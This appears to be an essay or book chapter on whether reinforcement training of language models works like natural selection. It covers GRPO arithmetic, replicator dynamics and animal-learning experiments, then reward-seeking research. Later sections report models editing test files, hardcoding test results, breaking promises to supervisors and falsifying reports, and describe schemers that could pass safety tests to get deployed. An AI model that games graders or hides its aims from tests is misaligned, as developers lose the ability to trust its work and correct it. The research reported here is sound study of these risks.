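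A third risk concerns side effects. When mutations spread through a population, harmless changes can spread along with useful ones, as they did in Hoy and colleagues' experiment. A gradient step doesn't move a weight that has no effect on the loss, unless the developers have added another rule, such as one that steadily shrinks all weights. Gradient descent can still have side effects, because a weight that helps with one task may also affect behavior that the training examples never test. These side effects don't come from random changes that happened to survive.

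## Training language models by sampling and reinforcing

Language models go through several kinds of training, and selection describes some of them much better than others. In pretraining, developers supply the text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and gradient descent raises the probability of the word that comes next in the text. This is instruction, because the text specifies the output whether or not the model would have produced it.

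In sample-and-reinforce training, which usually comes later, developers supply questions and a way to score answers, and the model produces the answers itself. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) expresses the difference as two objectives. Training on supplied answers maximizes the sum of their log probabilities, while training with rewards maximizes the average reward of the answers the model samples. The population here is real, because the model writes several competing answers before they are scored.

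### One round of training

A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. One round goes as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as "What is (36 + 22) × 6?" with four possible answers.
2. It samples a group of answers, say eight. They can differ because the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities.
3. A program gives each answer a score, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two of the eight are correct.
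4. The program subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. This gives each correct answer an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58.
5. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the probability of each sampled answer. The update then pushes the probabilities of the correct answers up and those of the wrong ones down, in proportion to their advantages.

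If all eight answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

Evolution strategies score varied copies of a network's weights, whereas GRPO keeps the weights fixed while it samples and scores different answers. It then uses a gradient to change the weights so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely. Each round therefore combines trial and error among answers with a guided change to the network.

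### Keeping only the correct answers

Filtered fine-tuning is a simpler method in which developers sample many answers from the model, discard the wrong ones, and train the model on the rest as if someone had supplied them. The weight update is the same as in pretraining, but the process is selective because the text comes from the model's own attempts.

The arithmetic is easy if each answer has its own adjustable probability. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an unreliable checker accepts them 25, 50 and 100 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, about 150, 150 and 100 remain. A model that fits these 400 answers exactly will have the probabilities 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. In general, if R is the chance that the checker accepts an answer:

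p′ = p × R / Σ(p × R)

The sum is over all the answers. This is Fernando and colleagues' form of the replicator equation for separate generations, with probability in place of a type's share of the population and R in place of its fitness. Under this equation, a variant that starts with no share never gains any, so the process cannot add new answers.

### The replicator equation in trial-and-error learning

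Economists and neuroscientists had already found the replicator equation in models of learning from reward. One starting point was Bush and Mosteller's rule, which Yang later adapted for grammars. In a version that responds only to rewards, a reward R for option i adds η × R × (1 − p_i) to its probability and shrinks the others in proportion. The learner chooses option i with probability p_i, so the gains and losses average out to:

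average change in p_i = η × p_i × (R_i − mean(R))

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that a version of Bush and Mosteller's theory for players in a game converges to the replicator equation as time becomes continuous. They gave conditions for this convergence in the working-paper version, so it does not hold for every form of the theory.

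Loewenstein (2010) derived the equation from changes in synapses, in *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration*. In one version of the rule, each synapse changes after a trial by:

change in W = φ × R × (N − mean(N))

W is the synapse's strength, φ is its learning rate, R is the reward, and N is a measure of neural activity, such as the activity of the receiving cell. The average change in W is φ × cov(R, N), so a synapse grows stronger if high activity tends to go with high reward. Loewenstein showed that a network with such synapses, choosing repeatedly between two options, follows the replicator equation on average. The network's structure affects only the learning rate.

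This result is less specific than it sounds, because the learning rate can depend on the choice probabilities. With two options, any rule that always moves toward the better one fits the equation if the learning rate can vary freely. *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games* adds that in some networks the learning rate can be negative, which would move choices toward the worse option.

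Fernando and colleagues accept that Loewenstein's model is selectionist in Price's sense, but say it selects "from a given stock" and cannot generate and test anything new. In actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, changes also depend on a covariance with reward. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* notes that this resembles the Price equation, but calls learning and natural selection fundamentally different processes.

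### Why the policy gradient is a different rule

A language model doesn't adjust its probabilities directly. It calculates a score, z, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

The policy gradient is the slope of the average reward with respect to whatever the learner can adjust. For answers with separately adjustable scores, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, give the ordinary gradient alongside an alternative called the natural gradient:

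ordinary: rate of change of z_i = p_i × (R_i − mean(R))

natural: rate of change of z_i = R_i − mean(R)

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, while the ordinary gradient measures it by how much it changes the scores. If v_i is the rate at which a score changes, softmax makes the probability change at this rate:

rate of change of p_i = p_i × (v_i − Σ p_j × v_j)

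Putting the natural gradient into this formula gives the replicator equation, but the ordinary gradient gives a different equation because it already contains a factor of p_i.

The difference can be large. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.01. Under the natural gradient, the last answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Under the ordinary gradient, the three scores initially change at rates of −0.009, −0.0009 and 0.0099. The probability-weighted average of these rates is −0.008082, so the last answer's probability grows at only 0.01 × (0.0099 + 0.008082), or about 0.00018.

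| Probability | Reward | Initial change, natural gradient | Initial change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.0090 | −0.00083 |
| 0.09 | 0 | −0.0009 | +0.00065 |
| 0.01 | 1 | +0.0099 | +0.00018 |

A higher learning rate could make up for the slower growth, but it wouldn't change the signs in the table. At first, the ordinary gradient makes the second answer more common even though it gets no reward. The second answer's score falls, but the most common answer's score falls ten times as fast, and much of the probability it loses goes to the second answer. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, a variant with below-average fitness always becomes less common.

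If the last answer were supplied as pretraining text, its score would initially rise at a rate of 0.99 instead of 0.0099, because the update wouldn't depend on the model producing that answer.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the match between natural gradients and the replicator equation and uses it to design a learning rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO with noise-free rewards as "pure selection" with replicator-type dynamics, but its equations show the difference between the two gradients. The factor that converts scores into probabilities appears twice in plain GRPO but only once, as in the replicator equation, in a version that penalizes large changes in the probabilities. In the example above, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the average speed of learning but not its direction.

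The two rules also differ when options earn equal rewards. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two such options stays constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that under the ordinary gradient, if both options earn the highest available reward, the ratio keeps shifting toward the one that started out more common. The proof covers a mixture of fixed behaviors whose proportions training can adjust.

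### Selection between two planted behaviors

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model that comes close to this ideal case. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on examples of two characters answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused to answer those labeled "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the reverse. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

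The model was then reinforced only for correct answers to questions with label A. It came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on label B. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed to answer them. Reinforcement on label B made the model answer mostly as Bob instead.

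This is good evidence of selection in Price's sense, because both behaviors existed before reinforcement and one displaced the other. In preliminary runs, accuracy measured by ordinary random sampling doubled from 30 to 60 percent, as one would expect if Alice's share had doubled and Alice had become no better at answering. But the researchers had planted and named both behaviors. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement can select between ready-made behaviors, but it doesn't show that models usually contain them.

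### Answers that share weights

In the derivations above, each answer or behavior has its own adjustable score. A language model instead uses the same weights for every answer to every prompt, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

Reinforcing sampled answers can lead a model to produce answers that were not in the sample. For example, suppose a solution has two steps, and a model gets each right 10 percent of the time, independently. Among 100 attempts, about nine will get only the first step right and about nine only the second. Suppose this time none gets both right, and the developers keep these 18 for partial credit.

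Half of the kept answers get only the first step right, and the other half get only the second step right. A model with a separate probability for each complete answer would learn to give only these half-right answers. A model with one setting for each step would learn a 0.5 probability of getting each step right. It would therefore produce the fully correct solution a quarter of the time, though that solution had never appeared in the sample. It would also get both steps wrong a quarter of the time, though the developers had discarded every such attempt.

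The first effect resembles sexual reproduction, which can combine useful genes from two parents, but it occurs in a single network whose settings affect many answers at once. "Selection" literally describes choosing which attempts to keep, but not how the network generalizes from them.

### Trait hitchhiking

Reinforcement can also spread features that nobody meant to reward. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, the animals also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use this comparison and derive a Price equation for such changes in language models:

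ΔT = cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

Each member of the population is a prompt paired with one possible answer. The trait s might be whether the answer agrees with the user, and T is the model's average level of that trait. An answer's new probability divided by its old one is ω, which serves as fitness. For a trait of the text itself, the transmission term is zero because the update doesn't change the words in a given answer.

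As before, a process's fit to the Price equation is not evidence that it works by selection. In the two-step example, the fully correct solution rises from 1 to 25 percent, so its ω is 25, even though it was never sampled or scored. The covariance includes that increase. It would also include the effect of pretraining on a supplied text, although such pretraining is instruction rather than selection.

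Soubki and colleagues tested the method on four-option arithmetic questions, using a model with half a billion weights. In all but one training condition, the prompts included a user's guess, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question.

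To measure how much the guesses influenced the model, the researchers gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong guesses, and checked whether its answers changed to match the guess. By the end of training, models whose training guesses had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong guess. In the other conditions, the guesses had almost no influence by then. The changes in influence implied by the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the guess.

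The result makes sense, because copying a guess that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as picking one of four options at random. But this makes the behavior a poor example of hitchhiking, because copying the guess helped cause the reward, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make Belyaev's foxes tame. In Sober's toy, where the smallest balls are also green, the ears are like greenness and the copying is like small size. Soubki and colleagues count any trait that the reward function doesn't explicitly target as a hitchhiker, which covers both cases.

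A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it was trained on arithmetic word problems. At the start, five of the features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong ones, and five with neither. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a given text would always produce the same feature values. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's answers continued to improve after that.

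The estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. Since the equation is an identity, this match mainly confirms that the sampling was accurate. The estimates require the updated model, so they can account for a change but can't predict it. Even so, the method could help developers notice an unwanted trait while it is still spreading.

### Choosing strategies and improving them

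Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether reinforcement improves a model's choice among its ways of solving a problem or improves the ways themselves. They used clock arithmetic with 11 numbers, and renamed the numbers so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a given number. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

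They first trained copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model on worked solutions with two to five steps. Some copies saw only forward reasoning, which suits evaluation problems, and others saw only backward reasoning, which suits inversion problems. A third group saw both. GRPO then reinforced correct answers to either equally easy problems or harder ones with six to nine steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder problems:

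| Reasoning in the examples | Problem type | Before reinforcement | After easy problems | After hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

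Before reinforcement, the models trained on both forward and backward reasoning used one or the other at random. Within about 40 updates on the harder problems, they were using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Models trained on only the wrong strategy for a type of problem hardly improved on it. When 90 percent of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90 percent of the solutions from models trained on both strategies used forward reasoning. A strategy can therefore become more common because the problems that suit it are more common.

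The backward-only models also improved from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on inversion problems, although they had no other strategy to switch to. This improvement belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation if strategies are the variants, but to the selection term if complete answers are the variants, as in Soubki and colleagues' version. As with Edelman's groups of neurons, the division between selection and transmission depends on the level of description.

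Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection the largest source of improvement in their experiments. That fits the results on evaluation problems, but the results on inversion problems suggest otherwise. Before reinforcement, the backward-only models solved 38.9 percent of hard inversion problems. If the mixed models were about as good at backward reasoning, always choosing it would have brought them to roughly 39 percent, but they reached 94.1 percent. In that case, most of the gain must have come from getting better at backward reasoning.

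### How much depends on the starting model

A model can't reinforce a correct answer that it never samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured this by training models to produce a particular movie quotation, with a reward only for getting the whole quotation right. They also made versions in which earlier training had raised the quotation's probability or suppressed it:

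| Model | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation made more likely first | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| All four models, quotation suppressed first | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed and the smallest succeeded once it had a good enough start, so size did not decide the outcome. When answers are sampled in groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 3.52 percent appears in about a quarter of the groups, and one with a probability of 0.48 percent appears in only about 4 percent. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its rise from 0.48 to 10 percent shows that it learned slowly.

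They also tried random rewards, which had surprisingly improved one family of models in earlier work. With a narrow set of math prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved again, while OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 percent on a test of arithmetic word problems but lost little on tests of other abilities. With a broad set of prompts, OLMo 3 got worse on all the tests.

Clay and colleagues argue that the narrow case arises because a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers more often. This helps if those answers are already right. The process resembles genetic drift.

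### The dispute over new abilities

Many researchers think that this training only makes a model more likely to use abilities it already had. Clay and colleagues trace the view to a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement. The reinforced models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models caught up when given many. For example, an answer with a probability of 3.52 percent has a 97 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Raising its probability would greatly reduce the attempts needed, but the model could already produce the answer.

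*Select and Improve* partly supports this view, since its models never developed a strategy that was missing from their examples. Although the models could solve the individual problems, they learned to solve chains of three to five only if the examples included chains of two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement taught a model to combine skills, and write that new abilities seem to emerge from prolonged reinforcement on difficult problems.

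Clay and colleagues instead blame the all-or-nothing reward. They tried rewarding partial success, much as a trainer shapes a pigeon's turns. When they rewarded partial matches to the movie quotation, Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48 percent to nearly 50 percent. They also trained a 7-billion-weight model on one problem from a difficult math competition. It started at 3.92 percent and reached only 10.2 percent when the reward depended on the final answer alone, but 92.2 percent when they rewarded each of five key steps. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

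These results show that partial credit can make learning much easier, but not that it creates abilities with almost no basis in the original model. In both successful cases, the model already produced the right answer occasionally. When earlier training had reduced the frequency of the right math answer to zero, partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6 but never led to a correct final answer. The five steps also came from a known solution, so the researchers had built a good deal of information about how to reach the answer into the reward.

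Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. Softmax gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense no answer is ever new. In practice, it matters whether the model could produce the answer in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, independently. The model can already do each step, but it will produce the whole solution only about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't solve the problem. If reinforcement on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will produce the whole solution 36 percent of the time.

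Each update changes what the model samples next, so repeated rounds can reach answers that the original model would almost never have given. This happens only if the rewards and the order of problems allow progress in small enough steps. Clay's and Krishnamurthy's experiments used small models and fairly narrow tasks, so their failures don't establish a limit on what longer training of larger models can achieve.

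## Whether selection by reward produces reward-seeking systems

Reinforcement makes high-scoring answers more common. A system can give such answers without any expectations about scoring, if past rewards have strengthened habits that happen to score well. A reward-seeking system, by contrast, chooses actions because it expects them to score well. So even if training selects whatever gets reward, it may not select systems that want reward, though people often infer that it does.

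The difference matters when the highest-scoring work is not the best work. When a faulty test would accept worse code, a programming model with good habits may still write sound code, while a reward-seeking model will write whatever it predicts will pass.

### Skinner on purpose

Skinner rejected the same inference about animals. In his 1981 essay on selection, he wrote that "the consequences of operant behavior are not what the behavior is now for". They merely resemble the consequences that shaped the behavior in the past. By analogy, a species has eyes because some earlier members could see better and were more likely to pass on the variation, not so that its members will see better. In a passage from his 1953 book, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5* (2016), he applies the idea to people, who act because of what followed similar behavior before, not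 because of what is about to follow.

Skinner is right that food a rat hasn't yet received can't make it press a lever. But earlier food may have led the rat to expect food and press the lever to get it. This expectation comes before the press, so it can cause the press. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular rat has such an expectation.

### Outcome devaluation

The standard experiment changes how much an animal wants an outcome and then tests whether the animal still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then paired illness with the earned food for the experimental group and with the other food for the control group. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer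 produced food.

The control rats pressed more than the rats that now disliked the food they had worked for. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general doesn't explain the difference. Pressing had earned both groups only good food, so their pressing must have depended on how much they currently valued the food.

The final test must leave out the food, because a rat that receives bad food after each press can learn from this new consequence. In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats while no pellets came. They pressed less than the controls only once pellets came again.

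Those rats were pressing out of habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less for food that has lost value after moderate training or in complex tasks, but keep pressing after extensive training. The review describes a model by Daw and colleagues in which the brain chooses actions using two systems. A "model-based" system predicts what an action will lead to and how good that is, while a "model-free" system learns the value of the action itself from past rewards. The model-free values take longer to become reliable, which would explain why habits take over with practice.

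Habits may depend on something other than the amount of practice, though. Dickinson argued in 1985 that they form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it has little chance to notice what happens when it presses less. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported a case in which extensive training did not produce such a habit. So extended training can make lever pressing insensitive to the food's value, but it doesn't always.

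This weakens the inference from selection to wanting. Food reinforced the same response in both kinds of rat, but only one kind responded because it valued the food. Even those rats wanted food, which is not the same as wanting reinforcement. Similarly, an AI model might want to finish the user's task without caring about the score. Devaluation can't separate the two aims in rats, because food that disgusts a rat also stops reinforcing its behavior. The rat experiments therefore show that selection by reward need not produce a reward-seeker, but they leave open whether it sometimes does.

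### Turner's argument about reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about artificial systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward, and argues that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents motivated mainly by reward in this sense.

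Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and gripping it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the reward doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce button pressing, and a robot that cares about clearing away trash would foresee that it would then clear away less.

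Turner gives two answers to the objection that training still selects for high reward. The first is that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. The second relies on the problem of correlated traits, which Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini raised about frogs and flies. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, training favors goal-seeking and reward-seeking agents equally.

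Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behavior with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it, even if they had never tried it.

All this is a strong case against the claim that reward *must* become the goal, but a weaker case that it won't, because that depends on which thoughts come before the reward. Turner grants that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may come to care more about reward itself. He also allows that training on many different tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, since every task would reinforce it, and says in the essay that he had not yet analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model.

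Turner had argued that agents would form other goals before they knew anything about reward. Language models are the most important exception, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement begins, so thoughts about reward can already be present. Turner later withdrew the argument for this reason, and now considers reward optimization more likely than it seemed in 2022. Another reason for this change is that models may have learned the stereotype that advanced AI always tries to maximize its reward, and may come to act on it.

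Turner argues that "reward hacking" does not refute the essay. Models often find ways to score well without doing what the developers intended, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model had opportunities to change its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

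The distinction is sound, since a model could cheat on tests out of a narrow habit. The experiment is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper with its reward, but a reward-seeker might not tamper if it were trying to please the existing grader or expected a penalty for interfering. Turner agrees that different motivations can lead to identical behavior. Even the phrase "high reward" in a model's output may refer only to doing the task well.

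### Three motivations that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a framework for comparing these possibilities. It treats an AI system's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect what the system does. Reinforcement gives a pattern more influence when the actions it favors earn reward. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a particular result.

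The framework uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a simple coding model, the arrows run as follows:

1. The model's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly a second network, called a reward model, rates the code.
2. These two results add up to the reward.
3. The reward affects how much influence the pattern behind the actions will have when the developers put the model to use.
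4. That influence affects what happens in the world afterward.

To predict how strongly training favors a motivation, one finds its aim on the graph and asks whether pursuing that aim would increase the influence in step 3. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can do this equally well:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected or at something that leads directly to it. Reward-seekers are the main example.
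- Schemers aim at something that comes after being selected, such as long-term power. They pursue reward only because they need influence to get what they want.
- "Kludges" are combinations of narrower drives that together earn the full reward. A model might have one drive to pass tests and another to please the reward model, without any general interest in reward.

If the scoring has flaws, the motivation the developers intended does not earn the most reward. For example, a model that wants only to write correct code loses reward whenever a faulty test requires incorrect code.

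Reward can't decide between motivations that earn the same amount of it, just as food could not decide whether Reynolds's pigeons would respond to the color or the shape. The outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes a motivation more or less likely to develop. They discuss several:

- Pretraining on human text still has a large effect on how models behave after reinforcement.
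- If training favors simplicity, a single general aim may have an advantage over a long list of special drives.
- There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favor schemers. But counting possible goals tells us little without knowing which ones networks tend to learn.
- Habits are quick because they don't require any reasoning about what will score well, which favors kludges.

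These considerations conflict, and nobody has measured how strong each is, so the framework is more useful for organizing the question than for answering it. It does help correct the simple inference, because reward-seekers are only one kind of system that earns maximum reward, and training need not reach the maximum. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that current models often finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward.

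Developers also select among models by testing them. For instance, they could credibly promise a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer might refuse because it wants the developers to deploy it. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving schemers, which are more dangerous.

### How varied training could favor reward-seeking

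Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a general aim has an advantage in unfamiliar tasks, for which a model has not yet developed a suitable habit. A toy model from 2026 makes this idea mathematical. It divides all attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones and others. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, s is their average reward and l is the average reward of the others, the overall average is:

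p × s + (1 − p) × l

The equations for how these quantities change resemble the replicator equation, with some additions. Reward-seeking becomes more common while s is greater than l. But both kinds of attempt also improve with practice, and at first nearly all the practice is on ordinary attempts, so the reward for ordinary attempts may catch up before reward-seeking has become common.

A simplified version shows why the number of training environments matters. Under the plain replicator equation, the ratio of reward-seeking attempts to others grows at a rate of s − l. Suppose this advantage starts at 0.4 and falls evenly to zero over 10 units of time. It averages 0.2, so the ratio grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Now suppose a model trains in n environments, and reward-seeking learned in one carries over completely to the rest, while ordinary habits don't carry over at all. The growth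 from all the environments adds up, and the factor becomes e²ⁿ:

| Environments | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 69% |

The full toy model behaves similarly. Reward-seeking takes over once the environments are diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more environments this requires. The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 differing environments, where learning carried over more easily between similar ones.

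The result rests on several assumptions:

- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or is not, and one number per environment describes the tendency.
- Reward-seeking attempts earn more than others at first, at least on average.
- Reward-seeking carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do.
- The effects of different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at ordinary attempts does not improve reward-seeking ones, or the reverse.

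The toy model's case for reward-seeking depends mostly on the assumptions that it earns more reward and carries over between environments. Both are plausible for a model that can guess what a grader wants, but ordinary skills can be general too. Arithmetic, for instance, is useful in many environments and requires no thought about reward. If such skills carry over as well as reward-seeking does, a greater variety of environments may not favor reward-seeking. However, the toy model probably understates the strength of reward-seeking by treating the two kinds of skill as separate, because a reward-seeker could also use ordinary skills. The toy model's author describes the assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

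### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and observe whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They define a grader as anything that scores or monitors a model's outputs.

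The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented a false claim about the grader as fact. They did this instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and respond the way the testers seem to want. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the trained models had no example of that behavior to imitate.

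In preliminary experiments, changing one belief gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that graders prefer a certain coding style may conclude that users prefer it too, and adopt it to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, for comparison, a fictional EU law. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred style A and the other authority preferred style B. A second copy learned the reverse. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as:

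grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, zero for one that ignores both authorities, and −100 for one that always follows the other authority.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favored. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points when choosing whether to build lists in a compact form or with a loop. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favor users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference less thoroughly and that the original model already leaned toward the grader.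 Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

### The results for o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They used three coding-style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies on different combinations of documents and tested them on 14 sets of tasks.

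On average, the later checkpoints followed the grader over each of the other authorities more strongly than the earlier ones did. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any preference they learned about. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but less consistent on some longer programming exercises.

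The researchers then used the same method to study honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the work without it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

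| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so that belief did not make it less honest. When it instead believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the documents also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

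Fixed habits don't explain this well, because the documents gave the model new information without rewarding either choice. The experiment resembles outcome devaluation, in which a rat learns something new about the food while away from the lever. The parallel isn't exact, since devaluation changes how much an outcome is worth, while the documents changed which action would lead to it. But a pure habit should not respond to either change.

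Reinforcement had already been shaping the early checkpoint, but its honesty depended much less on its beliefs about the grader than it did later in training. So selection by reward did not automatically produce reward-seeking, though reward-seeking did increase as training continued.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 researchers from the same two organizations had reported that explicit reasoning about grading became more common over this run. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues chose for its clarity, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. Reasoning about a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behavior, since a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. Anthropic came closer to a causal test with Claude Fable 5. When its researchers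 suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward in training.

### Reward hackers and the limits of the measurement

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On the choice between compact lists and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

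The documents did not mention editing test files, so these models had learned something more general than one way to cheat. This complicates Turner's distinction. Specification gaming and reward-seeking differ, but rewarding a model for the first can evidently increase the second. The much smaller change in Kimi suggests that the same kind of training can affect models very differently, although Kimi's documents were about OpenAI's leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company.

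A large grader gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so both fitness-seekers and schemers could have large gaps. A small gap doesn't rule out reward-seeking. In complex tasks the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents, and then even a reward-seeking model would not change its behavior. The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks.

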